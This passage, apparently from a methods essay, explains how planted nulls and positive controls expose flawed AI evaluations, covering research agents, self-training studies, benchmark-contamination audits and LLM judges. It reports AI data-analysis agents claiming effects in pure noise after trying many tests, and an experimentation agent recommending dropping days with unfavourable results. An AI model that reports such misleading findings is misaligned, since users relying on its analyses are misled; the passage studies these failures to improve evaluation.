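Grading only one unchanged copy of the program against the original would badly underestimate the false-alarm rate, though it would take much less work. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a negative control has to go through the entire analysis, including the rule that picks which result to report.

In their example, a single attempt looks convincing 2% of the time when there is no real effect. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of a convincing result rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If a real effect looks convincing 90% of the time, a convincing result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 45 at the 2% rate, but by only 2.7 at the 33% rate. A control that covers only one attempt would lead the researcher to multiply the odds by 45 instead of 2.7.

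The same applies to the false-alarm rate *f* in the earlier calculations of how much a measured gain is worth. If a loop chooses among 99 versions, *f* must be the share of 99-version null loops that report a gain of that size.

Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a clean control is sometimes impossible. Such a control should match the real case in everything that makes a result convincing, except for the effect itself. But some signs of quality result from the quality itself. For example, it is hard to produce a literature review that shows every sign of careful reading when nobody has read the papers carefully. In such cases, they suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether their results agree.

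### Questions whose true answer is "no effect"

A similar problem arises with AI agents that analyse data, which can try many statistical models in a few minutes and report the one with the clearest result. The planted null for such an agent is a dataset with nothing to find.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight series that might predict them. The agents had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the eight series were connected to the returns. The agents still reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of these datasets. A conventional test that corrects for the number of predictors found an effect in 8%. These datasets happened to contain more misleading coincidences than usual, which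 probably raised all the rates.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions of three agents, telling them to report success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. For comparison, Liu reran the two GPT models without the sentence.

| Analyst | Reports an effect when there is none | Reports an effect when a weak one exists | With the 5% rule, none exists | With the 5% rule, a weak one exists |
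|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

The weak effect explains 1% of the variation in returns. If a real effect is initially as likely as not, a positive report from Claude Opus 5.5 raises its probability to about 69% without the rule and about 94% with it. But a negative report from GPT-6.1 Sol with the rule lowers the probability only to 48%. The rule stopped the false alarms by making the agent almost unable to find a weak effect. Someone who tested the rule only on planted nulls would have considered it a complete success.

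Without the rule, the agents found real effects more often partly because they reported more effects, whether or not they were real. When Liu set the conventional test to the same false-alarm rate as each agent, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting the weak effect. The fourth agent, the open model Qwen3-32B, was worse.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how a planted null can fail. Liu had built its random shocks from a limited pool of real market data, so some sequences appeared more than once. Some of the agents' models matched a repeated sequence and used it to predict the next return, which was supposed to be unpredictable. Liu based the main error rates on freshly generated random numbers instead.

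Historical data can also provide a null. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses peer reviews from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so any analysis that attributes a substantial share of them to AI is almost certainly wrong.

If the data are real and the answer is unknown, an evaluator can make a null dataset by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) with 11 datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each original and each shuffled dataset 100 times, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names.

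The agent's answers leaned towards yes on five datasets, where they differed clearly from its answers on the shuffled data, and towards no on another five. On the remaining dataset, about student–teacher ratios, the average answer was a weak yes of 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those the agent gave on noise. Rewolinski and colleagues count six datasets in which a yes is not well supported, but in five of them the agent usually did not say yes. Relying on one run is risky, because at least one run on every dataset produced a yes.

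When the agent found strong effects in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an AI supervisor how stable the conclusions were did not help much, because its estimates on shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.18 with how the repeated runs turned out.

Shuffling every column is a rather easy null test because it also removes the relationships among the explanatory variables, which are a common source of false findings in real data. An agent that recognises complete noise may still report a false finding in a dataset where everything is related except the two variables in question.

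### Opposite answers from the same data

Studies without a known answer can show how much AI analysts disagree, but not how often they are wrong. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three real datasets. An AI auditor accepted 67% of them as methodologically valid. Even the accepted analyses reached opposite conclusions from the same data. On a question about television news and political views, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive.

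The instructions strongly influenced the analysts' conclusions. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the encouraged group, compared with about a fifth of the others, but the differences remained among the analyses it accepted.

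Having AI analysts review each other's work doesn't solve this either. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that much of the disagreement remained after peer review. Where the analysts moved closer together, they seemed to be copying example papers rather than correcting errors. Such agreement would not be evidence that the shared answer is right.

Users can also create pressure for a positive result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended leaving out days with unfavourable results. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests from users and proposals from the agent.

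A benchmark of statistical skill might not reveal this behaviour. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, based mostly on real data, with expert-checked answer keys. Each task requires one decision at a fixed 5% significance level, and the benchmark does not test whether an agent corrects for trying several analyses. An agent could do well on it and still report the best of twenty attempts when nobody has fixed the question in advance.

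Liu also replaced the agents' final decision with a fixed statistical test. The agents searched for a forecasting model as before, and the test was then applied to that model on 360 later months that the agents had never seen. This kept false alarms at or below 5%, but it detected the weak effect in only 25% to 28% of the commercial agents' datasets. A negative result is therefore still weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

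## What happened when known gains and known nulls were run through real evaluations?

Liu tested the forecasting agents on both known effects and planted nulls. Two other studies from 2026 ran both kinds of control through evaluations of language models. One evaluation showed gains in a model that had not changed, and the other missed most of a large planted effect.

### Can a model teach itself to solve new problems?

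*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied self-training, in which a language model trains on its own answers. If the model's score then rises, it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two, so researchers look at which individual problems the model starts or stops solving.

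The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each of three training rounds used 256 maths problems, and the training methods differed in where the answers came from and which ones they used:

- STaR, an established form of self-training, keeps the model's answers that match the answer key.
- Majority voting needs no key. The model answers each problem eight times and trains on an answer that agrees with the most common result.
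- A reinforcement-learning version uses the same vote as a reward, so it also makes the losing answers less likely.
- Distillation uses correct answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b.

Distillation served as the positive control, even though it is not self-improvement, because a stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one lacks. The planted null was a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B. The main test was 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, and every version of the model answered each problem 128 times.

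### Seven new problems without any training

An existing measure of new ability counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solves at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. The frozen copy left 25 problems unsolved in its first evaluation and solved seven of them in its second. By this measure, it had "expanded" to 28% of the previously unsolved problems, although it had not changed.

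In each of the seven cases, the model gave exactly one right answer. In one problem, which asks for a probability, it usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but it used the correct number in one of 128 attempts. Lucky successes like this are common. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

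Requiring two right answers removes all seven gains, so this stricter rule produced no false alarms in the single comparison tested. Xu and colleagues could make more comparisons because every training run had started with an evaluation of the untrained model, giving them eleven evaluations of the same model. They used each one as the "before" and each of the others as the "after", which gave 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons in which the model had not changed.

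Over all 110, 5.8% of the unreached problems still counted as expansion under the stricter rule, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 7.8%. One majority-voting run had scored 4.8%, which someone who believed the false-alarm rate was zero would have taken for a small real gain.

Raising the threshold further does not solve the problem in general. On AIME, the false-alarm rate came close to zero (0.3%) only when the rule required five right answers. On MATH-500, another maths test, the two-answer rule had a false-alarm rate of 12.8%. A few null runs are also not enough to choose a threshold. With only four of the eleven evaluations, the estimated false-alarm rate for the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used.

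*Excess Separability* (2026) describes the same mistake in a method for detecting signs of memorised benchmarks in a model's internal activity. The method compares its measurement with a placebo baseline, which its significance test treated as exact. The baseline's own error was 1.30 to 1.56 times as large as the random variation the test allowed for. If the two are independent, the total variation is 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test assumed. When the baseline's error was included, a finding that had seemed significant no longer was.

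### A separate test for each problem

Xu and colleagues gave up on thresholds. They pooled the eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model, and compared them with the trained model's 128 answers using Fisher's exact test. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training had changed nothing, all 1,536 answers would have come from equally good models, and the chance that both right answers would fall among the last 128 is

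(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.7%.

With only one right answer, the chance is 8.3%, so a single lucky answer no longer counts as a gain. Because each training run involves 60 such tests, a correction limits the expected share of reported gains that are false to 5%.

Xu and colleagues also checked this test on a known null by holding out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treating it as the trained model. None of the 660 tests showed a gain. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5% per problem, or with false alarms in up to 24% of runs.

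The main result concerns 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Change in average AIME accuracy, by run | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points | 2, 1, 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 points | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the vote | +1.6 points | 1 |
| Distillation (positive control) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points | 10, 11, 8 |
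| None (11 held-out evaluations) | – | 0 each time |

Self-training improved 0 to 2 of the 22 problems, a result that would be hard to interpret without the distillation runs. The problems might have been too hard for a model of this size, three rounds of training might have been too few, or the test might have been unable to detect an improvement. Distillation used the same model, source of problems, number of rounds and test, with about as many training examples as majority voting, and it improved 8 to 11 of the 22. So the problems were within the model's reach and the test could detect progress on them, which makes the self-training result evidence that self-training did much less.

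Distillation also improved the model far more than STaR did overall, but that does not explain its larger gain on the rarely solved problems. Xu and colleagues ran a regression comparing each method's effect on those problems with its effect on the rest. Distillation favoured the rarely solved problems more strongly than STaR did, by a factor of nearly seven in the odds of a right answer.

The positive control is much stronger than the gains one might expect from self-training, so it is weak evidence that the test can detect small improvements. Xu and colleagues calculate that the test has 80% power if training raises a problem's solve rate from zero to 2.4%, assuming two right answers are enough. In two of the majority-voting runs, the test found only four improved problems among all 60. With so few findings, the correction requires three right answers, which lowers the power to about 60%.

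### Seven ways to get the wrong answer

The rule that counted one right answer as a new ability was one of seven measurement failures in the study. Each led to a wrong conclusion until a control or further check exposed it.

| Failure | What it seemed to show | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model lost nine problems and gained six | The frozen copy |
| One right answer in 128 counts as a new ability | An untrained model gained seven of 25 unreached problems | The frozen copy |
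| A fixed limit on answer length | Distillation destroyed more abilities than self-training | A count of unfinished answers |
| Too few problems | STaR and majority voting did equal damage | A power calculation |
| One training run per method | Majority voting did less damage than STaR | Two more runs of each |
| A safety test with ten prompts | Self-training made the model refuse 10 points fewer harmful requests | A test with 50 prompts |
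| A null measured once | The two-answer rule had no false alarms | 110 null comparisons |

An unchanged model could lose nine problems, even though the software always picked the most probable next word, because a server processes many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word is most probable. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200. The result was far more stable when they measured how often the model solved each problem in 128 attempts.

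The frozen copy could not have exposed the problem with answer length, because a model that gets no further training doesn't change its style. After one round of distillation, the model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers it failed to finish, all of which the grader marked wrong, rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That comparison may overstate the benefit of distillation, since a long-winded model is more likely to finish its answers to easy problems, but it does show that the apparent damage came mostly from answer length.

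Testing a frozen copy also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Majority voting lost 0.55 problems for every problem gained in one run, and 1.53 and 1.33 in the other two. A study with only one run could have reported that the method mostly helps or mostly harms, depending on the run.

The three reinforcement-learning runs on AIME had a worse fault. Each ended with the model repeating itself until it reached the length limit. In one of them, someone watching only the training signal would have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of unfinished answers on the test rose from 47% to 96%.

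Some alarming results were real. On 1,163 maths problems of medium difficulty, STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had usually solved before. The frozen copy, evaluated as many times, typically lost eight. On more than half of the 106 problems, the success rate fell by more than the frozen copy's changed on any problem. In a majority-voting run, the model solved one problem in 104 of 128 attempts before training and in 8 afterwards. The trained model still converted 199 correctly to binary (11000111), but then miscounted the ones.

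### What remains uncertain about self-training

The study does not settle whether either kind of training gave the model abilities it had completely lacked. The untrained model never solved ten of the 22 problems in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved results on five of those ten and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). Xu and colleagues write that no self-training run got more than one right answer in 128 on any of the ten. Their results table contradicts this. It lists an improvement on one of these problems in a majority-voting run and another in the STaR run, and the test can report an improvement only if there are at least two right answers.

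Some of the problems may also have been in Qwen3-8B's original training data. The 2026 AIME came after that data ended, so that half of the test is less likely to be contaminated. Of its ten rarely solved problems, distillation improved six and self-training improved two, a difference that is also not significant (*p* = 0.17).

The training was short, at about 270 updates, and used one model. The training problems were also much easier than AIME, so a model that learns only from its own successes had little chance to practise anything as hard. Methods that generate harder problems as they go might do better. In three runs of the 50-prompt safety test on the same stored majority-voting models, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The study can rule out a drop much larger than 11 points, but not a smaller one that would still matter.

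### Planting benchmark questions in the training data

A model may score well on a public benchmark because it saw the questions during training. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests for this by asking each question in its public wording and in two new wordings with the same numbers and answer. A model that memorised the public wording should do better on it than on the new ones. If the model gets the original and one of the two rewrites right, its advantage on that question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the audit averages this advantage over all questions.

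To test the audit, they trained small models on four sets of data. One contained unrelated material and another contained arithmetic practice. The other two added 60 of the audit's 120 questions to the arithmetic practice, one in the public wording and the other in new wordings. They trained ten models per set in each of two model families, 80 in total. They fixed the analysis before the first run. The table compares the models that saw the questions with those that had only arithmetic practice.

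| Model | Planted questions | Added advantage for the public wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Public wording | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | New wordings | −0.2 points | −0.9 to 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Public wording | 4.3 points | −1.8 to 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | New wordings | −1.5 points | −4.5 to 1.6 |

The audit clearly detected the planted questions only in SmolLM2, the family that Opoku and Banahene had added as a replication. In Qwen, the model named in the original plan, the estimate was higher, but the results varied about four times as much between runs. With that much variation, ten runs could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 8 or 9 points.

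The signal in SmolLM2 was also not specific to the planted questions, because the models that saw the public wording had no larger an advantage on the 60 planted questions than on the other 60. Opoku and Banahene had expected some spillover and think the models learned the style of the whole question set. That is plausible, but it means this experiment does not show that the audit can detect memorised questions.

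### Was the rule for going on strict enough?

The plan allowed the audit to move on to real benchmarks if the public wording produced a measurable signal and the controls behaved well. Opoku and Banahene concluded that both conditions were met. The rule, as they describe it, sets no minimum for the signal's size or the detection rate.

Counting a success in either of two families makes a lucky pass more likely, but this is a minor problem. The *p*-value for SmolLM2 was 0.010, and doubling it to allow for two attempts gives 0.02. A bigger problem is that the experiment tested an easier task than the real audit. It compared the average of ten models with that of ten others that had not seen the questions, whereas someone auditing a published model has only that model and no uncontaminated one to compare it with.

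The real audit therefore needed another way to tell memorisation from a rewrite that is simply harder. Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 new maths problems and 40 new science questions that no model could have seen, and reworded them in the same way. The audit reports a suspicious advantage only if it is clearly above zero and stays so after subtracting the ordinary effect of rewording, with an allowance for error. With so few new questions, the estimate of that ordinary effect is very uncertain, which makes the full rule much less able to detect a real advantage. The next table shows how often simulated audits of 200 problems from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, detected a planted advantage.

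| Planted advantage | Detected without the correction for rewording | Detected by the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% |

The audit then examined five open models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. It reported no suspicious advantage in any of the ten cases. But if a model initially had a 50% chance of having a 10-point advantage on GSM8K, passing the full rule would lower that chance only to 49%.

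The rule for proceeding was therefore too lenient for anyone who wanted to draw conclusions from a negative result. A stricter rule could have required the full procedure to detect, for example, a 10-point advantage in 80% of simulated audits, and this audit would have failed it. Opoku and Banahene calculated the detection rates only after the audit, but they report them prominently and used them to design a larger audit, which they have not yet run, with 800 benchmark problems and 900 new ones. In simulations, the larger audit detects a 10-point advantage at least 95% of the time for each of the five models.

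### A contaminated model that passes

Opoku and Banahene also trained models on 100 of the 200 maths problems from the real audit and used the other 100 for comparison. In the first of these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the 100 planted problems rose from 46% to 61%. Its accuracy on the other 100 fell from 49% to 40%, because the training had damaged its arithmetic in general. The effect of planting a problem is the difference between the two changes, 15 + 9 = 24 percentage points.

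The same calculation gives 17.5 points on unseen rewordings of the planted problems, and the audit can detect only the remaining 6.5. Since half of the audit's problems had not been planted, its overall estimate rose by just 3.3 points, from −2.5 to 0.8. The full rule reported nothing, so a model deliberately trained on half of the audit's problems passed.

The pattern also held on average across four models with four training runs each. Planting a problem added an average of 25 points on the public wording and 19 on new wordings, so the audit missed about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). In StableLM-2-1.6B, the effect was larger on the new wordings than on the public one, so the audit's estimate moved in the wrong direction.

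The first attempt to plant science questions failed. The training examples ended with the letter of the right option, but the scoring software showed the model no letters and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each option's text. Training made the model favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the planted questions fell by 18 points. The training log looked normal. The failure was discovered because the plan required accuracy on the planted questions to rise by at least 5 points relative to the other questions, and it had fallen by 22.

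Opoku and Banahene had promised to stop there whatever the result, but they ran the experiment again with the text of the right answer in place of the letter. They disclose this and invite sceptical readers to discount the second attempt. This time the planted questions gained 49 points and the rewritten questions gained 51. The rewrites had changed only the questions, not the options, so a memorised answer worked equally well in both versions and the audit did not detect the memorisation. Rewording the options too left about 20 points of the gain, on average over four runs.

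When the same training was run with no planted questions, as a null, the two halves of the question set differed by at most 2 points, so the training procedure by itself does not explain gains of 20 to 50 points.

The two studies went wrong in opposite directions before the controls corrected them.

| | Xu and colleagues | Opoku and Banahene |
|---|---|---|
| Known gain | Training on a stronger model's solutions | Training on the benchmark's own questions |
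| Known null | Eleven evaluations of one untrained model | Similar training without the questions |
| What the evaluation got wrong | It reported new abilities in an unchanged model | It missed about three quarters of the planted effect on maths, and all of it on science |
| What a reader would have believed without the controls | Self-training lets a model solve problems it could not reach before | The five audited models had gained little from seeing the questions |

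### Other studies with known gains or nulls

Opoku and Banahene describe an earlier study by Xiao and Cheng that used 74 models with known amounts of planted benchmark data. The study measured how much higher models scored on the original questions than on reworded versions. This gap was 18.7 points larger than a clean model's when the models had trained on the test questions, and 1.2 points smaller when they had trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions. On one benchmark, however, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording because the rewrites were harder, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison would have wrongly accused all of them of training on the test questions.

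An evaluation with several strict conditions may be impossible to pass, and a positive control can check this. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that steer a language model by altering its internal activity, found that known effects passed its full set of tests in two model families. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) compares language models with recordings of brain activity and requires four kinds of evidence. An artificial signal added to the data met all four requirements. These results show that both audits can be passed, but not how often they would detect a real effect.

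*MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests whether Minecraft agents improve by using earlier experience. Its nulls are shuffled experience and experience from an unrelated task. With five runs per condition, all the 95% intervals included zero, even the one for an apparent drop of 33 points on one measure. A positive control would show whether five runs could have detected a realistic improvement.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a different problem, with tests for automated scientific discoveries. One common test checks whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future. A model that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checks whether the simplified model preserves chosen measurements of the original system, rejected it every time. On purpose-built systems, the two tests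 together accepted all 24 correct simplifications and none of 72 nulls. When a program had to find the simplifications itself, the tests accepted 17 of 24.

The same study looked at features, the patterns into which researchers break down a language model's internal activity. Researchers often label a feature by the word most strongly associated with it. The test for such labels rejected all 16 null features, so it seemed reliable. The study then removed features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. This happened for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control features. Some of the remaining labels may be right, since the removal test can miss real effects, but rejecting every null did not show that the accepted labels were correct.

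## How can a grader of open-ended work be tested?

No program can recognise a good literature review, so a model judge or a person has to grade it. To measure how often that grader errs, an evaluator can take reviews that experts have checked line by line and plant a mistake in copies of them, such as a citation that contradicts the sentence it is meant to support. She then mixes the originals and the altered copies in with the other reviews the grader has to grade.

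### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the planted reviews show that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. It also accepts 70% of 500 new reviews from the program. This pass rate, *p*, mixes correct and mistaken acceptances. If *g* is the true share of good reviews, then

*p* = sensitivity × *g* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *g*).

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 60%.

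Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model judges.

The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge that does better than random guessing (*J* above zero). If *J* is only slightly above zero, the correction is unreliable, because dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the pass rate and in the two measured error rates. The table assumes that 60% of the reviews are good and that the evaluator has 500 real reviews and 100 planted ones of each kind.

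| Sensitivity, specificity | *J* | Expected pass rate | 95% interval for the corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95% | 0.9 | 59% | 54 to 66% |
| 90%, 60% | 0.5 | 70% | 47 to 73% |
| 70%, 60% | 0.3 | 58% | 34 to 86% |
| 60%, 50% | 0.1 | 56% | No information: the formula gives −22 to 142% |

If the last grader's specificity were measured as 47% instead of 50%, the corrected share would fall from 60% to 43%, and a measurement of 53% would raise it to 69%. For the grader in the second row, errors of the same size would give 57% and 62%. The uncorrected pass rates of the two worst graders happen to be close to the true 60%, so a plausible pass rate is not evidence that a grader is good.

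Most of the uncertainty in the second row comes from the planted reviews. Even with an unlimited number of real reviews, the interval would extend about 10 points either side of 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing the calibration items between good and bad work to shorten the interval. In this example, an even split is close to ideal. If only 20% of the program's reviews were good, about 87% of the planted reviews should be bad, because the grader's mistakes on bad work would then matter most.

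The correction enlarges the measured gain and its standard error by the same factor, so it also does not make a small gain easier to detect.

A grader with a high *J* can still be misleading when it is used to detect something rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, uses a model to decide whether two reviewers made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its *J* is 0.84. If it called 5% of a large set of pairs similar (an invented figure), correcting for its error rates would reduce that share to about 2%. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with an underlying rate of up to 9%, so every pair it called similar could be a false alarm. The paper's intervals allow for this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the model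 makes different errors on pairs of human reviewers, which the calibration set did not include.

### When the error rates depend on the system

A grader that treats two versions differently can create a false gain as well as hide a real one. Suppose an old and a new version of the program both write good reviews half the time. The grader accepts 65% of the old version's reviews, as its measured error rates predict. The new version writes more polished prose, and the grader rejects 50% of its bad reviews, compared with 60% for the old version. This raises the new version's pass rate to 70%, a false gain of 5 points. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the old error rates, she gets 50% and 60%, which doubles the false gain to 10 points.

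Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the two values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one comparison in the case study, correcting the scores with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result, ranking the better model below the other. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was also further from the truth than the raw one.

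The evaluator should therefore plant mistakes in reviews from both versions and measure the grader's error rates for each version. If the two values of *J* clearly differ, she can't use one correction for both. If they don't, the sample may be too small to detect a real difference.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable with poor judges. It starts from a sample of the system's real outputs that people have marked, and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

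estimated share = share good in the sample + *w* × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The weight *w* depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose experts find that 58% of 100 reviews are good, while the judge passes 66% of those reviews and 70% of the full set. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 58 + 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 60%. A useless judge does little harm because its weight is near zero and nothing is divided by *J*. But the method needs reliable marks for real outputs, which planted mistakes can't replace, so it suits tasks that experts can grade slowly and at great expense, but not tasks that nobody can grade.

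### A grader that never says yes

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared several ways of using AI to review code. A reviewer makes claims about a file, for example that a function skips a security check, and a language model, the scorer, then marks each claim as real, not real or unverifiable. Kwon tested three scorers on fabricated claims and on real claims that a person had verified.

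| Scorer | Real claims confirmed | Fabricated claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Gemini | 6 of 6, all its own claims | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, on a local computer | 6 of 6 | 56 of 56 |

Codex called the claim unverifiable in all six tests on real claims. It would have looked perfect if it had been tested only on fabricated claims, because it confirmed none of them. If only a confirmed claim counts as accepted, its measured sensitivity is 0%, its specificity is 100%, and its *J* is zero. At those rates, Codex would confirm none of a reviewer's claims, whether the reviewer was always right or always wrong. The six tests used only three different claims, all from Gemini, so they are a weak basis for exact rates, but they were enough to stop Kwon from using Codex to measure error rates.

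*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the opposite fault in a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge caught exactly 20% of failed conversations, never flagged a good one, and flagged 4% of all conversations, the true failure rate would be 20%. The paper presents its own correction of the failure rate only as a rough illustration, because the correction requires the share of individual failures the judge catches, and the paper measured the share of failure patterns.

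This difference matters most when the judge reports no failures. If it catches every failure of one kind but none of four other kinds, it could report a failure rate of zero even when those four are common. The evaluator would have to plant failures of each kind to find out which ones the judge misses.

A grader that is too strict on one criterion can make different systems look equally bad. *TruthInsightBench* gave four research agents total scores between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between any two. All four received close to 0 of 10 points for testing their findings on other datasets and about 2 of 15 for testing rival explanations. The agents used the same underlying model, so they may have had the same weaknesses, or the judge may rarely award those points to any report. An expert could check the judge by adding the missing tests to one report and having it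 graded again. If the score did not rise, the judge would be failing to credit those tests.

### Obvious mistakes and plausible ones

Kwon's first fabricated claims were too easy. They included identifiers that did not exist in the code, and the Qwen scorer rejected all 206 of them across the four review methods and the three levels of difficulty Kwon had designed. The fabricated claims also carried labels containing the word "SEED". In a test with neutral labels, the scorer still rejected all 12 fabricated claims and confirmed all 35 real ones, so it had not relied on the labels.

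Kwon then made harder fakes by changing one thing in a real claim, either its location in the code, its meaning or a quantity. The scorer rejected all 12 fakes and confirmed 11 of the 12 real claims, abstaining on the other. Kwon had predicted that it would reject 40 to 75% of the fakes. But half of the fakes stated that the code was correct, which no genuine complaint would do, so the scorer could have rejected those without reading the file. Although it also rejected the other six, its true miss rate on fakes like those could still be as high as 39%.

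Another easy test is to hide weak work among real work. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lit2Test, a benchmark that asks models to propose a small experiment based on four related papers and to name a result that would prove the proposal wrong. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares proposals two at a time with their authorship hidden. Among the real pairs, the researchers hid proposals they had made from keywords and a template. The judge chose the real proposal in all eight of its hidden comparisons, and three human annotators did so in 11 of their 12 judgments.

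This shows that the judge can recognise very poor proposals, but the benchmark has to rank good ones. The researchers therefore damaged one part of a sound proposal at a time: its basis in the literature, its main measurement or the result that would refute it. When the defects were obvious, the judge preferred the undamaged version in all 120 comparisons, and its score for the damaged part fell by 1.7 to 2.0 points on a 0–4 scale. When they were subtler, the score fell by only 0.56 to 0.81 points, and the judge did not always prefer the undamaged version. Testing only with obvious defects would have greatly overstated the judge's ability to notice subtle ones.

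For the subtle defects, Wang and colleagues also made *sham edits*, which changed the wording in a similar style without adding a defect. The judge rated all 120 comparisons between an original and its sham edit as ties. Without these planted nulls, a judge that marked down any rewritten text would have seemed good at finding defects.

The order of presentation also mattered. The judge saw each of the 1,200 real pairs in both orders, and in 250 of them it changed its choice or declared at least one tie. The researchers left these pairs out of the ranking and reported them separately. Counting them as ties gave the same ranking.

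Human grades were a weak standard for checking the judge. The three annotators, all computer science undergraduates, often disagreed about which proposal was better, with agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human majorities agreed with the judge on 34 of 39 pairs, but this count excludes 21 pairs without a clear human majority, as well as the pairs on which the judge was inconsistent. With a planted defect, the evaluator knows which version is worse even if people would disagree.

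### Twenty-four results from eight files

Kwon also used planted defects to compare review methods. Eight code files each contained one defect, and each method reviewed every file three times. A method with two rounds of review found the defect in 18 of 24 runs, and a competing tool found it in 9. A standard test that treated the runs as independent gave *p* = 0.019, which most researchers would call significant.

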